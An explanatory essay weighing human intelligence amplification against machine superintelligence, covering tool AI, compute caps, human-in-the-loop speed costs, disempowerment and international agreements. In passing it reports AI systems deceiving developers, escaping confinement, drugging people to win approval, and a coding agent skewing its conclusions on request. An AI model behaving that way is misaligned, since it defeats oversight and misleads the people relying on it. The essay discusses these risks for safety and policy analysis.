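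Defenders do well when one repair protects everyone, as when a company fixes a software flaw before anyone exploits it, but badly when an attacker has to succeed only once and nobody can undo the damage. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think that harming people is generally easier than helping them, so they have argued that improving people's intelligence without also improving their morals could be dangerous. They concede that nobody yet knows how to make people reliably more moral.

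Unlike a university or a drug maker, a company that runs an AI model can keep some control over how people use it. A university can't take back the chemistry it taught a graduate who turns to crime, but an AI company can refuse a request, look for suspicious patterns of use or close an account. These safeguards depend on the company being careful and on people not having an equally capable model without them. They also require the company to monitor its users, which gives it more power over them.

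Some misuse involves no crime. In another part of their experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues told the coding agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis about immigration. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the share of reports in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, mainly because it left out the rule for deciding what would count as support. A researcher or government department that wanted a particular answer could get a professional-looking report this way, with accurate numbers and an unjustified conclusion. Journals could make this harder by requiring researchers to publish the rule before they run the analysis, and by checking that the final report applies it.

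## Is amplifying people a safer route to greater intelligence than building it in machines?

Amplifying people is probably safer if it means improving their own brains and there is time to do it carefully. But the most promising biological methods would take decades, while AI companies release stronger models every few months. People can gain much sooner by relying on AI, but then most of the added intelligence is the machine's, and the result is only as safe as the machine.

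### Why start with people?

A person who becomes more intelligent starts with the values she already has. She cares about her friends, dislikes cruelty and knows what a promise is for. Developers have to instill these values in an AI system through training, which can produce different values instead.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), one of the first people to work on alignment, explained why human motives are so alike. Evolution cannot build a complicated ability out of genes that many people lack. If an ability needed ten genes and half the population had each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Basic emotions such as anger and joy are therefore much the same in everyone, so people can predict each other by imagining themselves in each other's place. Imagining yourself in its place doesn't work for a mind with a different origin. Yudkowsky pictured a map of all possible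 minds where every human fits inside one tiny circle and an AI could be almost anywhere.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book that rewarding a behaviour can instil the wrong motive. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes one of their examples, our taste for sugar. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for finding energy-rich food, but they acquired a liking for sweetness, and their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet and contains no energy. Similarly, an AI that developers reward for winning people's approval might drug people to make them look happy if it had the power. Today's models learn from human writing and mostly behave decently, so they may be closer to the human circle than the map suggests. But good behaviour in conversation is weak evidence of what a model would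 do once nobody could correct it.

Biological improvement would also be slow enough to monitor. A child takes about 20 years to grow up, whereas a company can copy a finished model immediately. If the first enhanced children turned out callous or unstable, their parents and doctors would have years to notice before there were many more of them. If enhancement went well, it might produce researchers able to solve alignment before anyone built a superintelligent machine.

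### Vinge's easier road

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He thought amplifying people was very likely "a much easier road" than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making a mind. Building on that, he argued, ought to be easier than working out what people really are and then making a machine with all their abilities.

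Several of the projects Vinge recommended went ahead. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and Kasparov introduced advanced chess five years later. He also wanted access to computers and networks that didn't tie people to a desk, which phones now provide. But none of these projects made people superhuman. Chess programs surpassed their human partners, no implant has made a healthy person more able, and in October 2026 an AI found the core of the new method for 3-SAT with no human input. Superhuman intelligence may still arrive when Vinge predicted, but through machines alone, which he thought was the harder route.

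Vinge's reasoning failed because AI developers never had to work out what people are. They adjust billions of numbers until a network gives good answers, which AI Frontiers compares to watering a plant without knowing much about photosynthesis. This made powerful machines easier to build than Vinge expected, but also harder to understand. He was probably wrong that amplification was easier, but the difficulty of understanding these machines makes amplification look safer by comparison.

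Vinge ended up unsure whether amplification was safer. He didn't believe that governments could prevent superhuman machines, because every advance in automation gives a competitive advantage to whoever has it. He also didn't think people could confine one, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would eventually find a way out. He had hoped that amplification would offer "clearly safer approaches", since people would take part in the change themselves. But he feared that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", because millions of years of evolution have taught humans to treat competition as deadly. A mind built from scratch might be kinder, since it need not have the human motives that start wars.

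### Upgrading a bird into a 747

In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that upgrading a human brain would be harder than building an AI. Building a Boeing 747 is hard, he wrote, but enlarging a living bird to that size so that it still flies would be harder. He was arguing against a proposal to scan a human brain neuron by neuron, run the copy on a computer and gradually make it more intelligent. The computer would need more power than the brain it simulated. Researchers would also have had detailed scans of working brain circuits for years beforehand, and they would need to understand how those circuits produce intelligence to upgrade the copy. By the time they could do so, he argued, somebody would almost certainly have used the same knowledge and computing power to build an AI.

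That argument doesn't apply to embryo selection, which chooses among genes that people already have and doesn't require anyone to understand how a brain works. But Yudkowsky had another objection to modest enhancement. He argued that raising an average person to an IQ of 140 gives humanity nothing new, because such people already exist and can be hired. Only people beyond the present human range would add a new ability to deal with the greatest dangers, but the risk of insanity grows as a brain moves further from the design that evolution tested.

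In 2008, Yudkowsky was undecided about which route was safer. A kind person already has the complicated moral sense that an AI would need, but engineers could in principle give an AI cautious ways of deciding and wide margins for error, which the human brain did not evolve to have. He chose to work on AI mainly because he expected useful enhancement to arrive too late, and waiting for it would be disastrous if AI came first.

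In a 2014 article in The Conversation, Bostrom instead called enhancing human biology first "perhaps the most attractive path to machine superintelligence". He meant genetic engineering, along with better institutions. One genetic method, iterated embryo selection, would fit many rounds of selection into a single generation. *SRG 4*, a reading-group summary of his book *Superintelligence*, notes that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

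Bostrom expected machines to overtake even enhanced people, and to do so sooner because enhanced people would be better at computer science. He still favored enhancement on balance as preparation for machine superintelligence, because he thought having "a more competent breed of human" manage the change mattered more than having extra time. *The Central Argument Map*, a diagram of the reasoning in his book *Superintelligence*, lists cognitive enhancement both as a way to prepare for superintelligence and as a risk, because enhancement is itself one of the paths to superintelligence.

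### Stopping the race first

By 2025 Yudkowsky had changed his mind about what to work on. Alignment had turned out harder than he had hoped, and companies were training models rather than designing them with the safety margins he had imagined. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares argue that governments should first shut down the development of frontier AI. Humanity could then spend years or decades making some researchers intelligent enough to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence.

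Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's alignment researchers to alchemists. An alchemist who thought he knew how to turn lead into gold felt as sure as someone who really did know. Experiments usually correct this kind of error in science, but a failed attempt to align a superintelligence might kill everyone. Einstein needed little evidence to find general relativity, so a few people can reach the right answer without many failures. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people "one or two steps beyond" Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice their own wishful thinking and stop expecting bad ideas to work. This is a guess, because nobody has ever met such a person.

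They mainly mean biological enhancement. They cite conversations with biotechnology researchers and ask experts in the field to get in touch. They call humans "pre-aligned" because enhanced researchers would still have ordinary human brains and emotions, and would only need to become intelligent enough to solve the problem, not superintelligent. They admit the plan may fail and recommend exploring others as well.

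In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject enhancement as a way to win the race against AI. They compare an enhanced person competing with superintelligence to a cyborg horse, built with 1908 technology, racing a Ford Model T. A horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle, but nobody would have built one before the car, even by starting 20 years earlier. They think even enhanced researchers probably couldn't solve alignment under the pressure of an arms race.

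### When the added intelligence is the machine's

Using a language model doesn't give someone a different brain. How far the argument for amplifying people before building greater intelligence in machines applies to her depends on how much of the thinking she does herself and how much she leaves to the model.

An alignment researcher might want to find out whether a new model would deceive its developers. With a better brain, she might devise a test herself, understand why it worked and notice if it stopped working. If she asked an AI for a test instead, her motives would still be human, but the test would come from a system whose aims nobody has confirmed, and a misaligned model could suggest one that misaligned models pass. In the discussion below *SRG 4*, one reader proposed combining people with better and better AI to keep AI under control. Another replied that most of the superintelligence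 "would come from the AI, not from the people".

Yudkowsky and Soares oppose leaving alignment research to AI for similar reasons. They argue that an AI able to solve a problem that the best human researchers can't would be capable enough to be dangerous. Developers also have no known right answers to train it on, and no way to check that its solution is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares see less danger in narrower help, such as an AI that speeds up biotechnology.

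The case for amplifying people applies best to abilities they keep without the machine. Professional Go players improved by studying superhuman programs, and they choose their own moves in tournaments. A researcher who learns mathematics from an AI gains an ability she can use for her own aims, though she could also pick up the AI's mistakes. Relying on the AI's answers is less risky when a computer can check each step, as Lean does for a proof, than when she follows strategic advice she can't judge. Retained ability therefore matters for safety even when it doesn't increase current output. But these gains are small so far, and the biggest recent advances have come from the machine's own ability.

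### Would enhanced people speed up the danger too?

More intelligent people could also build dangerous AI sooner. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment before turning to human intelligence amplification (HIA), argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that enhancement reduces the risk of extinction from AI. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he collects the reasons it might increase that risk. He is mainly interested in large gains, of 30 or 50 IQ points.

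One of his arguments in favour is Bostrom's reversal test, a thought experiment. If making everyone less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the safest one, then raising it should help. *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives a possible answer, which is that laws, schools and customs have adapted to people as they are, so a fast change in either direction could do harm.

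The researcher Wei Dai once proposed increasing the number of geniuses through cloning or embryo selection, and trying to delay AI until they were old enough to work on alignment. In the discussion of his post *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a critic objects that existing geniuses have done more to advance unsafe AI than safe AI. More geniuses would probably speed up both kinds of work and bring the same disaster sooner.

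To illustrate the critic's reasoning, suppose that alignment needs 40 more years of thinking and superintelligence needs 20. If enhancement doubles the speed of all research, alignment takes 20 years and superintelligence takes 10, so superintelligence still comes first. The order can change only if enhancement speeds up alignment more than superintelligence. This could happen if AI progress also depends on work that intelligence can't speed up much, such as building data centres. Suppose superintelligence needs 15 years of construction and then 10 years of thinking. If enhancement quadruples the speed of thinking, superintelligence takes 17.5 years, but alignment takes only 10.

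Which case is more realistic depends on how companies would reach superintelligence. *HIA and X-risk part 2* distinguishes large training runs, which need a lot of money and hardware, from the search for new ideas, which researchers can pursue on ordinary computers. Extra geniuses would speed up the search for ideas more than the training runs, and regulators would find that search harder to detect.

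Benson-Tilsen also fears that extra talent would help alignment less than it would help efforts to make AI more capable. Capabilities researchers can try many things in parallel and quickly see what works. Alignment researchers can't yet experiment on the systems that matter most, and each has to understand why earlier approaches failed before trying another.

His main reply, in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, is that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. For example, anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but surgery requires knowing where to cut and what to do next. People building a dangerous AI can also fail repeatedly until something works, while alignment may have to work the first time, so foresight is especially valuable for alignment. This argument suggests that solving alignment may require more intelligence than people now have, but not that people would apply the extra intelligence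 to alignment.

### Intelligence is not wisdom

In this debate, intelligence mostly means the problem-solving ability that IQ tests measure. Wisdom includes judging which problems to work on, what could go wrong and when to stop. *HIA and X-risk part 2* compares raising only intelligence to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control.

Benson-Tilsen hopes that more intelligent AI developers would see the danger for themselves. Someone who has understood exponential growth since childhood would be frightened by a pandemic's first thousand cases, when other people would still think the number small. But a reader replied to *HIA and X-risk part 2* that millions of people already have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on the risks from AI. The reader concluded that strategic judgement may have surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Their inaction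 doesn't prove bad judgement, though, because some of those millions may have found the arguments weak or thought other people better placed to help.

For the same reader, the case for enhancement probably depends most on how much strategic judgement enhanced people would have. Benson-Tilsen guessed that strategic judgement, like philosophical insight, requires high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified. If so, a larger number of highly intelligent people would include more who have those traits, but also more who lack them, and AI companies can offer both groups money and prestige.

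Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced people would see through their own wishful thinking, which amounts to hoping that they would become wiser. No test of wisdom is as well established as the IQ test, so researchers could not easily select embryos for wisdom or tell whether a treatment had increased it.

People who rely on AI may face the same imbalance sooner, because they can do more than before while doubting themselves less. METR found that models' judgement lags behind their coding, and people in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments felt more confident with an AI assistant even when it misled them.

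### Who would get enhanced, and what would they want?

Enhancement could also change what people care about. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that enhanced people might turn against society if others persecuted them, or trust themselves too much because nobody around them could match them in argument. The first people to use a risky treatment might already be unusually reckless. If they formed a close community, they might share mistakes and persuade everyone else to go along with them.

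Yudkowsky and Soares would limit these dangers by choosing people who are already visibly altruistic, enhancing them slowly, and having them work in an institution with well-designed incentives. They admit that worrying about a power grab is reasonable. Benson-Tilsen instead assumes enhancement would be open to everyone, because he thinks restricting it would be impractical and ethically dubious. He also thinks wide access would help the majority restrain a dangerous minority. Both plans carry risks, since a small selected group could become Vinge's sinister elite and open access would enhance reckless people too.

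Selecting people for their character is also difficult with the most promising technology, which acts on embryos, because nobody can tell whether an embryo will grow into an altruistic adult. An institution could choose adults for their character, but there is no known way to make an adult much more intelligent. It could wait until enhanced people had grown up and hire only the altruistic ones, but the others could work for someone else.

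Greater intelligence doesn't by itself make people seize power. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* predicts that genetically enhanced people will work mostly within existing institutions, and that AI will too. If both predictions are right, enhancing people loses part of its safety advantage over building AI. But enhanced people would have reasons to cooperate that an AI may lack, such as families, friendships and fear of prison. They would also need sleep and couldn't make 10,000 copies of themselves. Some people do become tyrants, but societies have centuries of experience in restraining ambitious people and none in restraining a superintelligence.

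### Decades against months

An enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years, as a reader of the 2026 post *New cause area* pointed out. Nobody can yet produce a child with the large gains Benson-Tilsen has in mind. One optimistic estimate in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* is that the technology might take five to ten years with $200 million to $1 billion of funding. The first strongly enhanced researchers would then start work between about 2051 and 2061. Another participant guessed that gains of even 20 or 30 points were about 50 years away.

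Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* on timing gives several reasons to doubt that it would be faster. Geneticists can learn which genes matter by studying people who are already alive, whereas a researcher testing a treatment for adults might wait a year to learn about one volunteer. Adult brains have also lost much of their early flexibility. Animal tests are little help because there is no good measure of animal intelligence that applies to people.

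The *FAQ* accepts that genetic enhancement is almost useless if artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes within 15 years. By AGI it means AI that could improve itself and would probably take over the world. Benson-Tilsen argues that the effort is still worthwhile because nobody can be sure AGI will come that soon. The table shows what humanity would gain if enhanced people were ready in 40 years instead of 50. This assumes that AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, that it kills everyone if it arrives before they are ready, and that they would remove the danger once they were. The first two rows use his yearly chances, and the third uses a higher one.

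| Chance of AGI each year | No AGI within 15 years | No AGI within 40 years | Extra chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 13% | 5 percentage points |
| 10% | 21% | 1.5% | 1 point |
| 20% | 3.5% | 0.01% | 0.01 points |

Someone who thinks AGI will probably come soon may still find the work worth funding. If she gives the 20% rate a nine-in-ten chance of being right and the 5% rate a one-in-ten chance, the ten years are worth about half a percentage point. That could justify a research programme, but it is a poor reason to rely on enhancement, which would come too late in most of the futures she expects.

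Benson-Tilsen doubts the shorter forecasts partly because he thinks that current models get most of their abilities by imitating human work and that they remain much worse than people at finding new concepts. The mathematical discoveries of autumn 2026 count against this. Claude found the core of an algorithm that experts had widely thought impossible, so it wasn't copying a known answer.

Delaying AGI would also improve the odds. According to the *FAQ*, extending a pause by one year is worth as much as having enhanced people ready one year sooner. A child born through these methods in 2035 would still be in primary school if superintelligence arrived in 2042.

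## Could amplified people make superintelligence unnecessary?

People with strong AI tools could probably get most of the benefits expected from superintelligence, although some would come later. Making sure that nobody builds superintelligence anyway would be harder. A company that lets AI act alone can move faster than one that waits for people to decide, so relying on amplified people would require rules that bind both companies.

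Biological enhancement will probably arrive too late to help, so most people who want to stop short of superintelligence put their hopes in tools.

### Four proposals for stopping short

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made an influential case for tool AI while criticising the institute where Yudkowsky worked. A tool and an agent might both calculate which action would best achieve some result, but the tool shows its user the answer, while the agent carries it out. Google Maps is a tool because it scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can still choose another. Karnofsky thought that even an AI far more intelligent than people could work this way. If it needed more data, it could recommend an experiment and let people decide whether to run it.

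*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes building many AI services, each with a bounded task such as translating a document or designing an engine. Together they could do everything people want from a superintelligence, without any single system that pursues broad goals. One worry about superintelligence is that an AI told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. In Drexler's version, separate systems model cells, plan experiments and manage budgets, while doctors, patients and regulators keep the powers they have today. The collection might still count as a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition, so Drexler argues against building superintelligent agents but not against superintelligent abilities. He also admits that the services could help someone build a dangerous agent.

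In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) proposes stricter rules for AI systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence. The Go program AlphaGo is highly intelligent but narrow, and a self-driving car is autonomous but does only one job. He would make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable for any harm, and cap the computing that goes into any model at 10^27 arithmetic operations, more than any company had used when he wrote. Very few firms make the necessary chips, so governments could require them to build in controls. One such control would check a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded message. If the reply arrives within a millisecond, the chip can't be more than 150 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light.

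The cap would have to be lowered regularly. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. If other AI improved as quickly, the cap would have to fall almost a hundredfold in five years just to hold abilities steady.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre runs, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates and the political strategist Steve Bannon, and the AI Safety Newsletter later counted more than 50,000 signatories. In a US poll that the institute released, 64% opposed developing superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists,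 Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks", a lower bar than Bostrom's "virtually all domains", so the prohibition would apply sooner than it would under his definition.

| Proposal | Would allow | Would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | AI of any ability that calculates and reports | AI that acts in the world before people are very sure it is safe |
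| Drexler | Superhuman services, including automated AI research and agents with bounded tasks | Nothing by law, but he advises against general agents with broad goals |
| Aguirre | AI that lacks at least one of the three properties, within the caps | Superintelligence, and for now any AI with all three properties at the level of the best humans |
| The October 2025 statement | All AI short of superintelligence | Developing superintelligence without both broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support |

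### Would tools be enough?

Aguirre thinks tools could provide almost everything that people want from AGI. One of his examples is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which took about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4. It gave biologists a superhuman ability but, like a microscope, it can't act on its own. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could drive 20 to 30 years of remarkable growth even if nobody trained a bigger one. Nobody has tested that forecast, because companies have continued to train larger models.

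The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are harder to classify. Some of them hardly count as amplification, because people contributed little to them. But a model that produces a proof and leaves people to decide what to do with it is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, however intelligent it is. Aguirre would have more reason to worry about the same model, because its abilities are general and someone could let it act. He concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent.

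He also accepts that without AGI it would take longer to cure all diseases, and calls this "a real cost".

### Why tools tend to become agents

Customers usually want a job done, and advice is only part of the job. Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people who use Google Maps would rather arrive without driving than get good directions. An agent can do the whole job, so it will tend to outsell a tool that only gives advice.

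Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A program that chooses its next experiment can learn faster than one limited to the data people supply. Similarly, researchers who check a trial's results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the cases that a fixed plan would need. An agent can also choose what to read, which software to use and how long to spend on a question. Since an agent can always behave like a tool by taking no action, the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool.

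That last point is only about performance. The best agent may also be more dangerous, and people could reasonably accept somewhat worse results for more safety. But Gwern seems to have been right about where the market would go. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* describes how Karnofsky said in 2012 that tools should be our default picture of AGI, and Yudkowsky replied that this was not obvious. By the time of METR's second experiment, programmers were leaving agents to work alone while they did something else.

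Even a real tool can have large effects that nobody chose. Google Maps only displays routes, but when thousands of drivers follow them, the traffic changes, sometimes for the worse. A tool differs from an agent in that a human decides whether to act on its output, but that decision becomes a formality if the user carries out whatever the program recommends.

Karnofsky had already answered the objection that people would build agents to gain power over their rivals. He said that anyone who did so would be ignoring ordinary caution and should be stopped with security measures. So tool AI can't protect anyone unless somebody stops others from building agents.

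### The arithmetic of delay

Keeping people involved limits how fast a project can go. If people must do a share *h* of the original work at their old pace, and machines do the rest *s* times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much faster a computer gets when only part of a program is sped up. Gwern applies it to a trading program. If a human supervisor accounts for half of the time each decision takes, improving the program can at most double the speed of decisions. If people account for 5% of the time, the limit is 20 times.

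| Speed of the machines' part | People do 50% | People do 5% | People do 1% | No people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 16.8 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 19.6 | 91 | 1,000 |
| No limit | 2 | 20 | 100 | No limit |

The disadvantage of keeping people involved grows as the machines improve. If a firm's people still do five weeks of a project that once needed 100 weeks of work, machines ten times as fast cut the total to 14.5 weeks, against ten for a rival that uses no people. With machines a thousand times as fast, the firm takes just over five weeks and the rival about 17 hours. The firm could raise its maximum speedup to 100 times by cutting the human part to one week, but its people would then check only a fifth as much.

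Many projects also have to wait for physical processes. Suppose that 20 of the 100 weeks are spent growing cells in a laboratory, which nobody can speed up. With machines a hundred times as fast, the firm with people takes about 26 weeks and its rival about 21. Involving people is a much smaller handicap here than in trading, and a drug company might gladly accept the delay if their judgement prevented one failed trial.

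Drexler also thinks people can keep control without losing too much, because speed matters most in tactics, such as guiding a missile or trading shares. Strategy takes longer and the stakes are higher, so people have time to choose, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can offer them excellent options. For example, the United States planned its nuclear strategy over decades, although the plans provide for an immediate response. Drexler therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority.

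That seems plausible for presidents and chief executives. It offers little to everyone else, because a company whose directors choose between an AI's plans once a month may have no other employees.

### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the argument about competition to whole societies. They think economies and governments mostly serve people because they need them. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so companies have to make things people want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. If AI takes over their work, these reasons for serving people weaken, even if every AI does exactly what its owner intends.

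Governments funded largely by oil depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to citizens. A government funded largely by taxes on AI companies might become less responsive too. It could pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would give the state economic power over people who no longer had any over the state. Companies and individuals would also have less reason to pay for training in skills they expected AI to take over, which would make people even easier to replace.

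None of this requires superintelligence. A firm could replace its accountants, lawyers and designers with three narrow programs that all the proposals above would allow. Prohibiting superintelligence might slow the loss of influence but wouldn't prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing that loss.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress, but progress since 2025 gives little reason to expect an interruption. A better objection is that people can keep power after they stop being useful. Pensioners do no paid work, yet politicians seek their support because they vote. Norway has prospered from oil and remained democratic, perhaps because it was a democracy before it found any. If so, people should secure their rights while they are still useful to employers and governments.

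### What waiting costs

About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might save many of them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If all goes well, superintelligence gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which means about 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, it kills everyone at once. Launching it increases the average person's remaining life as long as

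(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence only raised the average from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

Launching superintelligence later is usually an option, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait while research makes the launch safer. In his model, about one person in 40 dies during each year of delay. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Under his formula, the best time to launch is then when the risk has fallen to about 19%, which takes a little over nine years if it starts at 50%. A 19% risk is slightly worse than one round of Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver, but Bostrom rejects the comparison because people who refuse to launch superintelligence will die anyway.

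Amplified people could make a longer wait worthwhile. If doctors and biologists with better tools halved the death rate, fewer people would die during the wait, and by the same formula it would be best to wait about 15 years, until the risk was down to 10%. Bostrom says that a foreseeable 90% drop in age-related decline might justify waiting 50 years. But he doubts that medicine will advance that fast without superintelligence, because new treatments need long trials and then take years to reach most patients.

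In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the calculation leaves out future generations, the risks people would choose to take, and their consent. He thinks developers should first have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom says that he counts only people now alive and that his models don't by themselves support any policy. Leaving out future generations matters a great deal, because extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later. Bostrom himself found in 2003 that, if those people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

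### Rules that bind every competitor

A rule that applies to every firm removes most of the disadvantage of keeping people involved. If every firm has to leave 5% of the work to people, none can go more than 20 times faster than people working alone, and a firm that obeys doesn't lose its customers to one that has dismissed its staff. Medicine already works a little like this, since no drug company can get ahead by skipping the regulator.

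For superintelligence, the rule would have to cover every country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations as the proposed limit.

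Under the agreement, people could keep using existing models, which would preserve many of the benefits. But companies could also keep replacing staff with those models, so the agreement would do more to prevent superintelligence than to protect people's influence. Scher and colleagues admit that it would sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry and create some openings for authoritarian rule, and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

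Pauses can also go wrong. Bostrom warns that development might move to secret or military projects, or that a short pause might become a permanent ban. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, causing a dangerous jump in AI capabilities when it ended. He would rather move quickly towards AGI and then pause briefly, when researchers have the actual system to test. But this requires a developer with a long enough lead to stop, and he says the leading company is only a few months ahead.

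Liability would be quicker to introduce than a treaty. Suppose an autonomous agent saves a company $10 million a year compared with a safer tool, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year, so a company liable for all of it would choose the tool. But a company worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year and it would choose the agent. Aguirre would therefore make executives personally liable in some cases and let judges halt dangerous projects in advance. Nobody can collect damages after human extinction, so he relies on the computing caps to prevent the worst outcomes.

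### Making it pay to employ people

Governments could also change which kinds of AI are profitable. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists who studied the customer-support agents, argues that researchers, companies and governments put too much effort into imitating people and too little into extending what they can do. When AI makes workers more productive, employers still need them, so the workers can bargain for a share of the gains. If AI replaces them, they lose that power and depend on whoever owns the machines. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because people without bargaining power can't easily change the arrangement.

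Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation creates less wealth in the long run. If inventors in ancient Greece had automated every job of their time, people would have had plenty of pots, tunics and free time, but no antibiotics or aeroplanes. Most of the improvement since then came from doing things nobody could do before.

He blames the tax system for part of the imbalance, because the United States taxes wages more heavily than income from capital. If two companies each make a billion dollars in profit, the one with a thousand employees generates far more tax than the one with none. Taxing labor and capital more evenly would help in close cases. A worker might cost $60 an hour, including $15 in tax, while an AI does the same work for $50. Without the tax, the worker would be cheaper, at $45. But if the price of the AI falls to $5, no tax cut will save the job. Governments also can't simply tax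 the AI that replaces people and spare the AI that helps them, because the same model may do both in the same office.

Some customers will pay for a person to do work that a machine does better. Chess programs have played better than any human for years, yet people still watch grandmasters play each other. Patients may want a doctor to give them bad news, and defendants may want a human judge. Such preferences could support many jobs, but not jobs like balancing an electricity grid, where customers don't care whether a person does the work. Customers also need an income to act on their preferences. Aguirre cites models by the economist Anton Korinek and colleagues in which wages rise as AI takes over parts of jobs, then collapse when it takes over too much. Preferences for human work might delay the collapse, while limits on AI might prevent it.

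### Where the companies stand

Meta says it wants to amplify people, but with superintelligence. In his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg promised everyone an AI that would help them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with other companies' plans to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity living on handouts. The letter doesn't explain how people who consult their assistants would keep up with a fully automated company, or whose interests the assistants would put first. Aguirre wants AI assistants to have a legal duty of loyalty to their users, like the one a lawyer owes a client.

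Microsoft comes closer to the proposals for bounded tools. Mustafa Suleyman, its head of AI, used the phrase "humanist superintelligence" in 2025 for very advanced AI that works for people and stays within limits. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the company's draft rules put human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Its models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get around a rule. When Microsoft published the draft in September, it hadn't yet used it in training. It plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. A model that sometimes fails at a task because it follows its rules may lose customers to one that doesn't, so Microsoft has an interest in its competitors being bound by similar rules.

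The philosopher Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Humble Superintelligence*, suggests designing a superintelligence to doubt itself, act in small steps and seek others' approval before doing anything disruptive. This might be much safer than a superintelligence that did whatever it thought best. But it would have to wait for people to answer, so, like a tool, it would fall behind a rival that didn't wait.

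The other extreme is "handover", in which humanity gives AI control over its future. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that many people she met in San Francisco's AI circles regard this as one of the better outcomes. Her evidence is three weeks of conversations and some published essays, so it can't show how common the view is. She asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would have consented to the handover.

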